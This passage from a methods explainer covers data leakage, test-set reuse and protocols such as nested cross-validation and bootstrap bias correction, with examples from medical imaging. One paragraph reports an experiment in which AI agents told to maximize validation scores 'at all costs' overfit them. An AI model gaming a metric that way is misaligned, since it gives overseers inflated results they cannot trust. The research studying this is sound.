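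Duong and colleagues had made a similar mistake. In the first version of their paper, they compared test images that had copies with test images that seemed clean, and estimated that leakage added less than 0.5 points. They later withdrew that estimate because their search had missed most of the copies and the two groups of images came from different sources. Of the 87 test images with no detected link, 74 were gliomas from a source that contributed no gliomas to the training set. The networks did badly on these images, but that could be because the source was unfamiliar.

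The source of an image can also reveal its label, because in the Nickparvar collection the scans with and without tumours mostly come from different places. Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier on file information alone, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. It distinguished tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%, compared with 96.7% for a ResNet-50 and 98.9% for the best network. Networks do not receive this file information, but resized images can keep traces of earlier processing.

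Splitting by patient does not solve this. In the study by Duong and colleagues, a program given only an image's size, shape and colour format still separated tumour from no tumour with 93.0% accuracy after a patient-level split. Always answering "tumour" would be right about 75% of the time. When they covered the tumours in the test images, the accuracy of the ordinary control fell only from 85.6% to 83.0%. They also trained classifiers on tumours from the Cheng collection and tested them on SARTAJ tumours that were not copies. These classifiers identified the tumour type correctly in 36% to 39% of cases, compared with 33% expected from guessing. A high score on the merged collection is therefore weak evidence that a network can recognize tumours, even after a patient-level split.

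### Audits of published studies

*Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 studies against three criteria. A study had to keep each person's data on one side of the split, test its model on an independent dataset, and control for factors such as age and scanner type. Two studies met all three criteria. Seven tested on independent data, and nine controlled adequately for such factors.

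The studies with the weakest methods reported the highest accuracy. Accuracy averaged 78.5% in the 27 studies that clearly split by person and 91.3% in the 11 whose methods were unclear. The other six, which Young and colleagues rated at high risk of leakage, reported 95% to 99%. This pattern fits the experiments on brain slices, but it doesn't show how much leakage inflated accuracy, because the studies also differed in their patients, data and diagnostic tasks. Studies could also be rated high risk either for splitting by slice or for having no separate validation or test data. The review's one direct comparison, a fall from 94% to 66%, has the same figures as the VGG16 result from Yagis and colleagues and is not independent support.

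The review also reports that the share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% (two of three studies) in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. Because the earlier period contains so few studies, the drop is weak evidence of rapid progress.

Across 478 studies of computer-aided Alzheimer's diagnosis, those with more participants tended to report lower accuracy. Leakage could contribute, since Yagis and colleagues found that it inflated accuracy most in small datasets. Small test sets also produce more scores that are high by chance, which researchers can then select and publish. But larger studies usually include a wider range of patients, which makes diagnosis harder, so it is unclear from these studies how much of the difference comes from inflated scores.

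Research on COVID-19 had broader problems. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviews papers that used chest X-rays or CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images) to diagnose the disease or predict its course. Screening left 319 papers, of which 61 met the quality requirements for detailed review. None described a model of potential clinical use. The journal version (2021) covers 62 papers and reaches the same conclusion.

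Leakage was only one of the reasons. Of the 61 papers, 54 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. Some used public images with no way to confirm that the patients had COVID-19. Others took their comparison scans from children, so a network could have done well by recognizing age. Thirteen papers reported tests on data from another source, but in one of them the supposedly external collection contained both training datasets. This is overlap leakage, which the researchers had apparently not noticed.

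### Choices made on test data

Even when no patient is in both the training and test sets, researchers can use test scores to make modelling choices. Del Pup and colleagues separated people this way in their EEG experiment, but using the test person's data to decide when to stop training still inflated accuracy.

In the BRISC2025 study, Huang and colleagues' network labelled 20 of the 856 test images with tumours as healthy. After inspecting the test results, they required the network to be at least 95% sure before it called an image healthy. This reduced the missed tumours to 4 but added one false alarm among the 139 healthy images. This is selection leakage. Overlap can't explain the improvement, because the network and the images stayed the same. Huang and colleagues disclose how they chose the setting and describe the result as exploratory. The stricter rule might well catch more tumours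 in other datasets too, but these images can't show how many.

Most papers give too little information to tell whether something similar happened. Yagis and colleagues list nine studies of Alzheimer's disease or its early stages that clearly split their data by slice, with accuracies from 90% to nearly 100%. For five of them, the list shows only a training set and a test set. If the researchers compared epochs or networks on held-back images, they must have used the test set, but the list does not show whether they made such comparisons. Roberts and colleagues excluded 215 deep-learning papers on COVID-19 for poor documentation, and 132 of these (61%) did not adequately explain how the final model was selected. Some of the 132 may have used a proper validation set without describing it.

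Evaluation problems are easier to see in competitions, because the organizers hold back a second test set. On Kaggle, participants see their scores on a public test set while improving their entries, but a private set decides the final ranking. The differences between entries' public and private scores indicate how noisy the evaluation was. In five of eight medical-imaging competitions, this noise was larger than the winner's lead over the entry at the edge of the top 10%. In a sixth, on outlining collapsed lungs in X-rays, scores dropped on the private set by more than the winner's lead. The winner's lead exceeded the noise in only two competitions, on COVID-19 and on outlining nerves. A typical paper that ranks a dozen networks has no private test set, so readers cannot tell whether the winner would keep its lead on one.

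## Is reusing a test set as harmful as it sounds?

Textbooks say to use a test set only once, but many machine learning researchers have ignored this rule for years, and the field has still made progress. Researchers have reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 ImageNet images, which serve as both validation and test data because the official test labels are not public. Fregonara and colleagues list widely copied programs that use the same images for both purposes, including the official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a standard toolkit for training networks. The example scores the network on these images after every epoch and keeps the best version. If reuse did as much harm as theory allows, much of a decade's reported progress on ImageNet would not be real.

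### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether reusing a test set is harmful by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, collecting 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 from the same sources as the originals. Existing classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new ImageNet images and 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 images.

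The classifiers' relative scores suggest that the drop in accuracy on new images is not the result of years of tuning on the same test images. If later classifiers had improved mainly by fitting the old images, their lead over earlier ones should have shrunk on new images, but it grew. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier led a method that predates deep networks by 12.8 points on the old images (98.4% against 85.6%) and by 22.4 points on the new ones (95.5% against 73.1%). Across all the classifiers, each extra point on the old images went with about 1.7 extra points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking barely changed.

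Recht and colleagues think the accuracy fell mainly because the new images were slightly harder. As in the original project, they had paid online workers to pick the images that showed a given object. They used each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it, to make three versions of the new ImageNet test set, and checked the labels in all three by hand.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy from the old test set |
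|---|---|---|
| To match the old images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Picked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Picked most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of images alone changed accuracy by 14 points. Reuse could still have had an effect. Recht and colleagues point out that it might have caused about the same drop in accuracy for every classifier, which would leave the ranking intact. A harder test set also spreads out the scores of classifiers that used to be close to 100%, which could hide a small amount of overfitting by the later ones.

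In the first row of the table, accuracy fell by almost 12 points even though workers had picked the new images as often as the old ones. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the fall to noise in the selection frequencies, since only about ten workers had judged each image. The new candidates were probably less clear than the old images, so a high frequency among them was often due to luck. When 40 workers judged each image, the average frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Selecting the classifier with the highest test score inflates its score in the same way.

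After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop. Reuse may account for some of the remainder, but so may other differences between the images. Luck in picking the best score could explain only a small part of it. For a classifier with 76% accuracy, the standard error on 50,000 images is 0.19 points, so even the best of 1,000 equally good, independent classifiers would score about 0.6 points too high.

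### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions largely avoid the problem of mismatched images, because the organizers usually split one test set at random into a public and a private part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared scores on the two parts in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, using the private score to estimate true performance. The two scores agreed closely in most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. Even among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the gap was typically about a percentage point or less.

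A stricter test did find signs of overfitting. Gaps too large for a random split to explain were more common than expected, especially among the top submissions. But this test can detect very small effects when a test set has more than 100,000 cases, and it assumes submissions are independent, although many used the same software. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that slight overfitting may have occurred without changing which submissions ranked near the top.

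In five of the accuracy competitions, the average gap was larger than about 2 points. Roelofs and colleagues treat these as outliers because the test sets were very small or were not split randomly into public and private parts. But they are the most relevant cases for a paper with 200 test scans. The appendix lists fewer than 1,000 public test cases for eight of the accuracy competitions, including four of the five outliers. The fifth outlier used brain recordings from only seven people.

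A small test set did not always produce a large gap. The competition with the most submissions, 35,247, asked entrants to predict how people vote and showed almost no sign of overfitting. The appendix lists 696 cases in its public test set, but the main text lists 249,344, so the competition is strong evidence on small test sets only if the appendix is correct. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting from reuse.

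A more recent review, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), also found that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though with considerable variance. But Kaggle results may understate the harm in ordinary papers. Kaggle participants see only an overall score, while the researchers in the invented paper have the test labels and can study every scan that a network misclassifies.

### Why reuse does less harm than theory allows

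The most pessimistic theory assumes that researchers use earlier scores to build the next classifier. Suppose 100 programs guess at random which of 200 patients have a disease. The best will score about 59% on average. A researcher could get a higher score by reversing the answers of every program that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote of all 100. Each program now has a small lucky advantage on these 200 patients, and the vote combines these advantages to score about 71%. On new patients, the vote would still be right half the time. With k programs and n patients, the inflation from this trick grows roughly as √(k/n), compared with √(ln k/n) for picking the best program.

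Researchers rarely do anything like this on purpose. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) offers one explanation for why they don't do it by accident either. Someone who reacts only to clear improvements over the previous best score learns little about the particular test cases. Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard that enforces this rule by updating the best score only after a large enough improvement. When they applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the rankings were very close to the original ones.

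Classifiers also tend to make the same mistakes, so trying another one adds little chance of a lucky score. Mania and colleagues found that all 66 ImageNet classifiers they studied were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on the same 4.7%. They calculated from standard theory that researchers could score about 257,000 classifiers, fixed in advance, on 50,000 images with at most a 5% risk that any score would be off by more than one percentage point. Accounting for the classifiers' similarity raises that number at least fourfold. With 200 test cases, no amount of similarity gives this guarantee, because even a single classifier with a true accuracy of 85% would more often than not score more than a point off.

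ImageNet's 1,000 classes provide further protection. A random guess among 1,000 labels is almost always wrong, so its score gives little information about the correct labels. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved that the number of scores needed to reach a given inflation grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Their best deliberate attempt to overfit ImageNet, which used a good classifier to narrow each image down to its most likely labels, gained about 3 points from 5,000 scores.

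This helps little in medicine, where the only labels are often "diseased" and "healthy". Having many classes also does not reduce the role of luck in picking the best of several finished classifiers, because the standard error of an accuracy score does not depend on the number of classes.

A newer explanation is that successful methods have short descriptions. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models on eight datasets, guided by validation scores. A fresh agent given only the training data and a summary of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) largely matched the first agent's results. A summary that short can hold very little information about individual validation cases.

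Bertran and colleagues also gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data, but this advantage disappeared when fresh agents worked from short summaries. The protection therefore depends on how researchers use the test set. It may also be weaker when a benchmark reports many criteria. Allouah and Duchi (2026) showed this with deliberate attacks in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, but they leave open how often it happens in ordinary work.

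### Choosing a classifier with flat cross-validation

Flat cross-validation similarly uses the same scores to choose a classifier and to estimate its accuracy. These scores are too high, but they may still identify a good classifier. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, tested this with 12 algorithms on 115 two-class datasets. They split each dataset in half six times. On one half, they chose an algorithm by flat cross-validation and again by nested cross-validation, which repeats the tuning within each round. They measured the accuracy of both choices on the other half.

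The two methods chose the same algorithm 62% of the time, compared with 8% expected by chance. On the 32 datasets with at least 2,000 cases, they agreed 71% of the time. Wainer and Cawley repeated the comparison with only the three strongest algorithms, which were random forest, the support vector machine and gradient boosting. Gradient boosting builds small decision trees one after another so that each corrects earlier errors. With these three algorithms, the two methods agreed 71% of the time overall and 80% on the larger datasets.

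When the methods disagreed, the choice usually made little difference to accuracy. Wainer and Cawley called a difference irrelevant if it was smaller than the error in the nested estimate, which is the gap between that estimate and the accuracy on the other half. They used the smaller of the two chosen algorithms' errors. The difference in accuracy averaged 0.4 points below this threshold (95% interval 0.3 to 0.7). Always using random forest, without comparing algorithms, gave a difference 1.1 points above it. Comparing algorithms was therefore worthwhile, but the benefit of nested cross-validation generally didn't justify the extra computing.

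The standard for an "irrelevant" difference is lenient on small datasets, where an accuracy estimate can easily be several points off. The average also includes all the cases in which both methods chose the same algorithm and the difference was zero. However, the 38% disagreement may make flat cross-validation look worse than it is, because Wainer and Cawley did not measure how often nested cross-validation would choose the same algorithm if they divided the data differently.

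None of the 12 algorithms had more than three hyperparameters, and Wainer and Cawley are less confident about comparisons where the number of hyperparameters varies widely, as it can with deep networks. Cawley and Talbot had already found that a classifier with a separate hyperparameter for every feature usually did worse on new data than a simpler version.

Wainer and Cawley also limit their advice to people choosing a classifier for their own problem. They warn scientists not to rely on flat cross-validation as evidence that one algorithm is better than another, and their own rankings show why. Averaged over all the datasets, nested cross-validation ranked random forest first, the support vector machine second and gradient boosting third. Flat cross-validation reversed that order. Gradient boosting had one more hyperparameter than the other two, which may have given it more room to overfit.

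### When the harm is small

The harm depends heavily on the size of the dataset. In their tuning experiment, Fregonara and colleagues compared the test accuracy of two settings, the one that did best on test data and the one that did best on validation data. The table shows the difference, averaged over eight networks per dataset.

| Dataset | Task | Total examples | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
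| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 2,767 | 1.8 points |
| MNIST-1D | Recognize simplified digits | 4,000 | 1.1 points |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 4,076 | 1.3 points |
| CoLA | Is a sentence grammatical? | 9,594 | 0.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Recognize objects in photographs | 60,000 | 0.1 points |

Even the smallest of these datasets is almost three times the size of the one in the invented paper. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reviews studies that also found worse results on test data than on validation data, especially in datasets with about 1,000 cases or fewer. Fregonara and colleagues used random search, and they caution that searches guided by earlier results could overfit more.

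Narrow leads are less reliable than wide ones. In the study by Recht and colleagues, large differences between classifiers persisted on the new ImageNet images, but the first-ranked classifier fell to third and the fourth-ranked one rose to first. Only 0.4 points had separated those two on the old images. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a similar case from a Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson. The team that led the public ranking had repeatedly adjusted its entry to raise its public score, and it finished eighth on the private data. The top ten teams were close together.

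Fregonara and colleagues reported stable rankings averaged over 30 runs, but most papers have only one run. Within a single run, tuning all eight networks on test data instead of validation data changed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs, depending on the dataset. Two runs that both tuned on validation data but used different random splits disagreed on the order of 2.5 to 7.2 pairs. A ranking from one split can therefore be unreliable even when nobody has tuned on the test set.

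The harm also depends on whether researchers want to choose a classifier or report its accuracy. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) compared programs that choose classifiers and settings automatically, and found slightly better results on validation data than on test data. Because this was true of every method, using the validation results would not have changed the main conclusions much, but the accuracy figures would have been too high.

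Reusing a test set can inflate the winner's score without leading to a bad choice. The inflation is greatest when the twenty networks in the invented paper are equally good, and then a hospital would do equally well with any of them. Reuse is easiest to defend when the test set is large, the gaps between classifiers are wide, and nobody needs an exact accuracy. It is harder to defend in the invented paper, which has only 200 test scans, so that a one-point lead amounts to two scans, and which states an accuracy of 90% in its abstract.

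## How can one dataset give an honest score?

Researchers who can't collect more patients can still report an honest score if they choose the best classifier using some patients and score it on others. The simplest way is to divide the patients once into three sets, one for training the classifiers, one for choosing the best and one for scoring it. Other protocols make better use of a small dataset, but they take more computing time or give a less direct estimate.

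### The three-way split

1. Assign each patient, with all of their scans and any copies, to the training, validation or test set. Keep the share of diseased patients about equal in all three.
2. Fit every preprocessing step on the training set alone, and apply it unchanged to the other two sets.
3. Train every candidate on the training set and score it on the validation set.
4. Use the validation scores to choose the classifier, its settings, its stopping point and the threshold for a positive diagnosis.
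5. Score the chosen model once on the test set, and report that score whatever it is.

The result estimates one particular model's accuracy on new patients from the same source. This protocol needs no extra training runs, but it would leave only 640 of the invented paper's 1,000 patients for training and 200 for testing.

*Guided Co-Attention with Adaptive Gating for Multimodal Medical Data Fusion* (2026) provides an example of step 4. It reports how many abnormal cases a classifier finds when it clears about 95% of the normal ones. The researchers picked the threshold that came closest to 95% on the validation set, then applied it unchanged to the test set.

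Some processing can safely come before the split. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, allow steps that treat each case separately, such as taking the logarithm of a measurement, if no earlier step had to be estimated from the data. Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, also accept removing features that barely vary, since this does not use the labels. The small effects Roth found for rescaling suggest that doing such steps before the split does little harm, but fitting them on the training set takes almost no extra work.

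Sauer and colleagues point out that researchers who get a disappointing test score must either accept it or treat the test set as tuning data. They also warn that researchers can tune without realizing it. Someone who tries three ways of filling in missing values and keeps the best has tuned a hyperparameter, even if the methods section mentions only the classifier's settings.

After the test, the researchers can retrain the chosen model on all 1,000 patients. Its reported score will then usually be slightly too low, because the tested model learned from fewer patients. Sauer and colleagues recommend leaving the test patients out of the final model only when the dataset is large or retraining is impractical.

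### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation puts every patient in a test set once. A researcher who compares 12 classifiers with 20 settings each has 240 candidates.

1. Divide the patients into five outer folds.
2. Set one outer fold aside, and divide the remaining patients into five inner folds.
3. Cross-validate all 240 candidates on the inner folds, refitting the preprocessing each time, and pick the one with the best average score.
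4. Train that candidate on all the patients outside the outer fold, and score it on the outer fold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other four outer folds, and report the average of the five scores.
6. To get a model for use, cross-validate all 240 candidates on the whole dataset and train the winner on every patient.

Flat cross-validation of 240 candidates with five folds takes 1,200 fits. The nested version repeats this for each of the five outer folds, which takes 6,000 fits, plus five refits in step 4. Step 6 adds another 1,201. Trying several options for a preprocessing step multiplies the number of fits. With three ways of filling in missing values, the 240 candidates would become 720, and steps 1 to 5 would take 18,005 fits.

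*Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues, 2017) describes an arrangement that saves computation by reusing the outer folds as inner ones. With K folds and C candidates, it takes K²C + K + 1 model fits, including the final one, or 6,006 here.

The five outer scores may belong to different classifiers, such as a random forest in three outer folds and a support vector machine in the other two. Averaging them is still valid because the average estimates how well the whole procedure works, here "cross-validate these 240 candidates and take the best". Tsamardinos and colleagues report that students often ask which of the models trained along the way they should keep. None of them is kept, because the final model comes from step 6. The nested score is usually a little too low for that final model, because each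 scored model was trained on only 80% of the patients.

The classifier has to be chosen inside the inner loop. If a researcher instead runs nested cross-validation separately for each of the 12 classifiers, tuning only the 20 settings inside, each classifier gets a fair score. But if the abstract reports the highest of the 12 scores, that figure will tend to be too high because it is again the best of many.

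Varma and Simon's tests on meaningless data showed that nesting removes the optimistic bias, but the result of a single run still depends on how the patients were divided into folds. Krstajic and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the whole procedure with new folds and reporting the average, lowest and highest scores. They used ten folds and 50 repeats at both levels, which required 250,000 fits per setting, and relied on cloud computing to make this practical. With 240 candidates, the total would be 60 million fits. The range of scores shows how much the division into folds matters, but not how much the score would change with different patients, because every repeat uses the same ones.

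Wainer and Cawley found that researchers who only want to pick a good classifier can often skip nested cross-validation. Nesting matters when they also want to report the chosen classifier's accuracy.

### Correcting the score without more training

Flat cross-validation scores every candidate on every fold. Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, use these scores, without further training, to estimate how much the best candidate's score is inflated.

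1. Cross-validate all the candidates and find the one with the lowest overall error.
2. In each fold, take the overall winner's error and subtract the lowest error that any candidate reached in that fold.
3. Average these differences over the folds, and add the result to the winner's cross-validated error.

If e_k(c) is the error of candidate c in fold k, w is the overall winner and w_k is the best candidate in fold k, the estimated bias is

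(1/K) Σ [e_k(w) − e_k(w_k)]

The best candidate in a single fold owes part of its lead to luck in that fold, much as the overall winner owes part of its lead to luck in the whole dataset.

Tibshirani and Tibshirani tried this on the activity of 4,718 genes in 128 tissue samples, some healthy and some from tumours of the central nervous system. They used half the samples for ten-fold cross-validation and half for testing. The lowest cross-validated error was 4.7%, and adding the correction of 2.7 points raised it to 7.4%. The error on the test half was 8%. Over 100 repeats, the corrected error averaged 7.3% and the test error 7.8%.

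They also showed that inflation can distort a comparison between classifiers. On 40 artificial cases with 1,000 meaningless features, the lowest cross-validated error averaged 38.4% for shrunken centroids and 47.5% for a support vector machine, although both had a true error rate of 50%. The correction raised these averages to 51.1% and 49.8%.

The correction becomes unreliable when the folds are small. When the same 40 cases were split into ten folds of four, the corrected error for a nearest-neighbour classifier was 57.7%, well above the true 50%. With five folds of eight, it was 52.4%. Tsamardinos and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every fold contains one patient. With many candidates, at least one will probably be right about each patient, so the lowest error in every fold is zero and the correction doubles the winner's error, which would turn 70% into 140%. In their simulations,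 the correction was too small with 20 or 40 cases and too large with 60 or more.

Their own method, bootstrap bias-corrected cross-validation, avoids small folds by pooling the predictions from all of them.

1. Cross-validate all the candidates. For every patient, save each candidate's prediction from the round in which that patient was held out. This gives a table with one row per patient and one column per candidate.
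2. Draw rows from the table at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some patients appear several times, and on average about 37% do not appear at all.
3. Find the candidate with the best score on the drawn rows.
4. Score that candidate on the patients who were not drawn.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times and report the average score.

The model to use is the winner of ordinary cross-validation, retrained on all the patients. With 240 candidates and five folds, the whole protocol takes 1,201 fits, of which 1,200 are for cross-validation and one is for the retraining. Steps 2 to 5 require no more fits because they only resample a table. If patients have several scans each, step 2 should draw patients rather than scans, for the same reason that a split should keep a patient's scans together.

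Tsamardinos and colleagues tested the method on simulated predictions in 196 settings, with 20 to 1,000 cases and 50 to 2,000 candidates. Flat cross-validation overstated accuracy by up to 17 points, and nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. The corrected scores were 1.3 points lower than the nested ones on average and 3.4 points lower at worst, with 20 cases. The team then trained more than 135 million models on small samples from nine real datasets. Both methods had low bias, although it varied between datasets. With 40 cases, nested cross-validation overstated AUC by about 0.03 on two of them.

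This method separates choosing a candidate from scoring it less strictly than nested cross-validation does. Data from patients left out of a draw is not used to score the candidates in step 3, but it was part of the training data for the classifiers whose predictions are used there. Support for the method therefore comes mainly from experiments.

In *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML*, Paraschakis, Castellani and colleagues (2024) cross-validated 766 candidates on samples of 50 or 500 cases and calculated a lower limit that should be below the winner's true AUC at least 95% of the time. When they ignored the selection, the limit was below the true AUC in only 28% to 90% of runs, depending on the dataset. With the bootstrap correction, it was below in 92% to 100%. The limits were not very informative for 50 cases, typically falling 0.13 to 0.24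 below the true AUC, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for 500 cases. Three of the four researchers worked for the company that sells the software they used, and two of them had helped devise the method, so an independent test would be useful.

Both correction methods assume a list of candidates fixed in advance. Paraschakis and colleagues say it is unclear whether the bootstrap correction is still accurate when a search program uses earlier scores to choose the next candidate. Nested cross-validation can handle such a search because the program restarts from scratch for each outer fold.

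### Test sets that must serve again

Collecting new test data for every classifier is sometimes too expensive. The standard remedy is to limit how much each test reveals. Someone other than the developers, or a program the developers cannot bypass, keeps the test labels and answers the developers' questions.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call their version a reusable holdout. For each classifier that a developer submits, the program does the following:

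1. It compares the classifier's training score with its score on the test set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training score, so the developer learns only that the scores roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the test score with a small random error added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. It stops answering when the budget is used up.

Random noise also blurs the threshold, which makes it hard to learn anything about individual test cases. Dwork and colleagues proved that with a large enough test set, the answers stay accurate even if the developer uses each one to design the next classifier. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, provided that few of them use any of the budget. Deep networks would use up the budget quickly because they often fit their training data almost perfectly. The proof allows other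 estimates, so a developer could submit a validation score instead of the training score.

*The Ladder* describes a simpler leaderboard, which publishes a new score only when it clearly improves on the previous best. The organizer can set the required margin in advance or use one standard error of the difference between the new classifier and the previous best, calculated from their case-by-case differences. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the published best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test cases. They also attacked a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 test labels by combining random guesses that had scored well. An ordinary leaderboard gave the combination a strongly inflated score, while the Ladder's score was off by no more than chance would explain.

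These proofs are of little use to a study with 200 patients. The table shows how many test cases are needed to guarantee, with 95% probability, that the scores are within 5 points of their true values. The figures in the first two rows come from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, and the others come from the explicit formulas in the two papers.

| Use of the test set | What the developer learns | Test cases required |
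|---|---|---|
| One classifier, chosen beforehand | Its score | 740 |
| Twenty classifiers, all fixed beforehand | All twenty scores | 1,340 |
| Twenty submissions to the Ladder | The best score so far | 240,000 |
| Twenty submissions to a reusable holdout with a budget of one | A score for each, until the budget runs out | 4.5 million |

The last row would rise to about 90 million if any of the twenty classifiers could use up some of the budget. With 200 test cases and 20 submissions, the Ladder's guarantee allows an error of more than 50 points. These are worst-case figures, and both methods may work well with far fewer cases than the proofs require, as the Ladder did under attack. But a researcher with 200 patients can't rely on the proofs. The Ladder would also leave gaps in a results table, because it gives no score for a classifier that doesn't take the lead.

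Medical devices raise the same problem, since manufacturers want to update their software without recruiting new test patients each time. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, including researchers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), judged that existing methods need "immensely large datasets". They reduced the feedback to a yes or no for each update, but this still leaks some information about the test data, because the developer can respond differently to each answer. With 15 updates, there are 32,767 versions the developer might submit, depending on the answers. The simplest safeguard divides the permitted risk of a wrong approval among all of them, which makes approval very hard to get. Feng and colleagues allow for the similarity between versions, and pass the unused risk on to later tests when an update succeeds.

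One simulation started from the best possible model, so every update made it worse, and the developer tried to overfit 100 test cases with 50 updates. Testing each update separately, with a 10% risk of error each time, approved at least one worse model in 75% of runs. By the end, these tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025. The corrected procedures kept the risk of any wrong approval at 10%. In a second simulation, with 800 test cases and mostly useful updates, the simplest safeguard approved two of 15 updates on average, and the best new procedure approved 5.5. The methods ranked in the same order on updates to a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure, tested on 500 intensive-care admissions.

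A regulator deciding on an update needs only a yes or no, but a paper usually has to report an accuracy figure. Feng and colleagues partly address this by testing whether an update improves the AUC by at least a stated amount, so each approval also gives a lower limit on the gain.

Old test data can also be useful for checking updated models. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), a study of medical devices that keep learning, proposes measuring each version's performance on earlier datasets as well. A drop can be a concern if those datasets represent some of the device's current patients.

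### The invented paper with nested cross-validation

The researchers in the invented paper need to choose one of their twenty networks and a stopping epoch. Nested cross-validation suits them because it tests on all 1,000 patients instead of 200.

They divide the patients into five outer folds of 200, with equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients. For each outer fold, they divide the other 800 patients into five inner folds of 160. They train each network on 640 patients at a time and record its accuracy on the remaining 160 after each of the 50 epochs. They average these accuracies over the five inner folds and pick the network and epoch with the highest average. Finally, they train that network on all 800 patients for that number of epochs and score it once on the outer fold. Each inner round of training therefore splits the patients into groups of 640, 160 and 200, the same sizes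 as in a three-way split.

Choosing the epoch takes no extra training runs, because each run passes through all 50 epochs. The estimate takes 500 runs plus five refits, and producing the final network takes another 101, for a total of 606, compared with 20 in the original paper.

Suppose the chosen networks label 163, 171, 168, 174 and 169 patients correctly in the five outer folds. The total is 845 out of 1,000, or 84.5%, instead of the 90% in the original abstract. The standard error is roughly 1.1 points, compared with 2.5 for a single test set of 200, although this estimate ignores the overlap in training patients between folds. If one network won in three of the outer folds and two others won once each, the abstract could say, "Choosing among twenty networks by cross-validation gave an accuracy of 84.5% on patients not used in the choice." The paper would separately name the network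 chosen from the full dataset, without presenting 84.5% as that network's measured accuracy.

The comparison must include every network the researchers tried. If they had dropped five others after seeing poor scores on these patients, leaving those five out would hide part of the selection.

Researchers who can't do 606 runs can use the bootstrap correction, which needs only 101. It is less certain how well the correction works for deep networks and their many epochs, because the experiments by Tsamardinos and Paraschakis used classifiers such as random forests and support vector machines. If 101 runs are still too many, researchers can use the three-way split, which needs only 20 but gives a noisier score.

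### What an external test set adds

All of these protocols estimate performance on new patients from the same source. If every scan came from one hospital, the training and test patients share its scanners, referral habits and labelling methods. A network that relies on a quirk of that hospital will do just as well on the test patients, however carefully the researchers split them. In the Nickparvar collection, for example, the source of an image often revealed whether it showed a tumour, and splitting by patient did not change this.

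An external test set comes from a different hospital, country or period, so it can reveal such dependence. It can also reveal score inflation from before the study. If earlier teams developed the twenty network designs by comparing scores on the same public collection, no new split of that collection can remove the effect of their choices.

External scores are sometimes higher than internal ones. *STREAMLINE* (2023), a study that predicted sleep apnoea at sleep centres in several countries, retested its models on separate replication data. For apnoea defined as at least five breathing interruptions an hour, scores fell significantly, in one case from 0.873 to 0.796. For the stricter definition of at least 15 an hour, scores tended to rise, but they used a different measure. The scores that fell were areas under the precision-recall curve, which depend on how common the condition is, so a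 different mix of patients could explain part of the fall even if the models ranked patients equally well.

Sauer and colleagues consider external testing worthwhile once a model has done well on new patients from its own source. As with the original data, researchers should check the external data for shared patients and copied images, and should choose the model and its threshold before looking at the scores. Such a check would have exposed the overlap between SARTAJ and the Nickparvar collection. If researchers test all twenty networks at the second hospital and report the best one, they have used that hospital's patients as validation data too.

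## Is the winning classifier really better?

One classifier can lead another by chance even when their test scores are unbiased. Suppose the researchers in the invented paper choose two networks before testing them, and the first classifies 172 of the 200 test scans correctly and the second 170. Both scores are unbiased, but a test on another 200 patients could easily have put the second network ahead.

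### How often the runner-up could be as good

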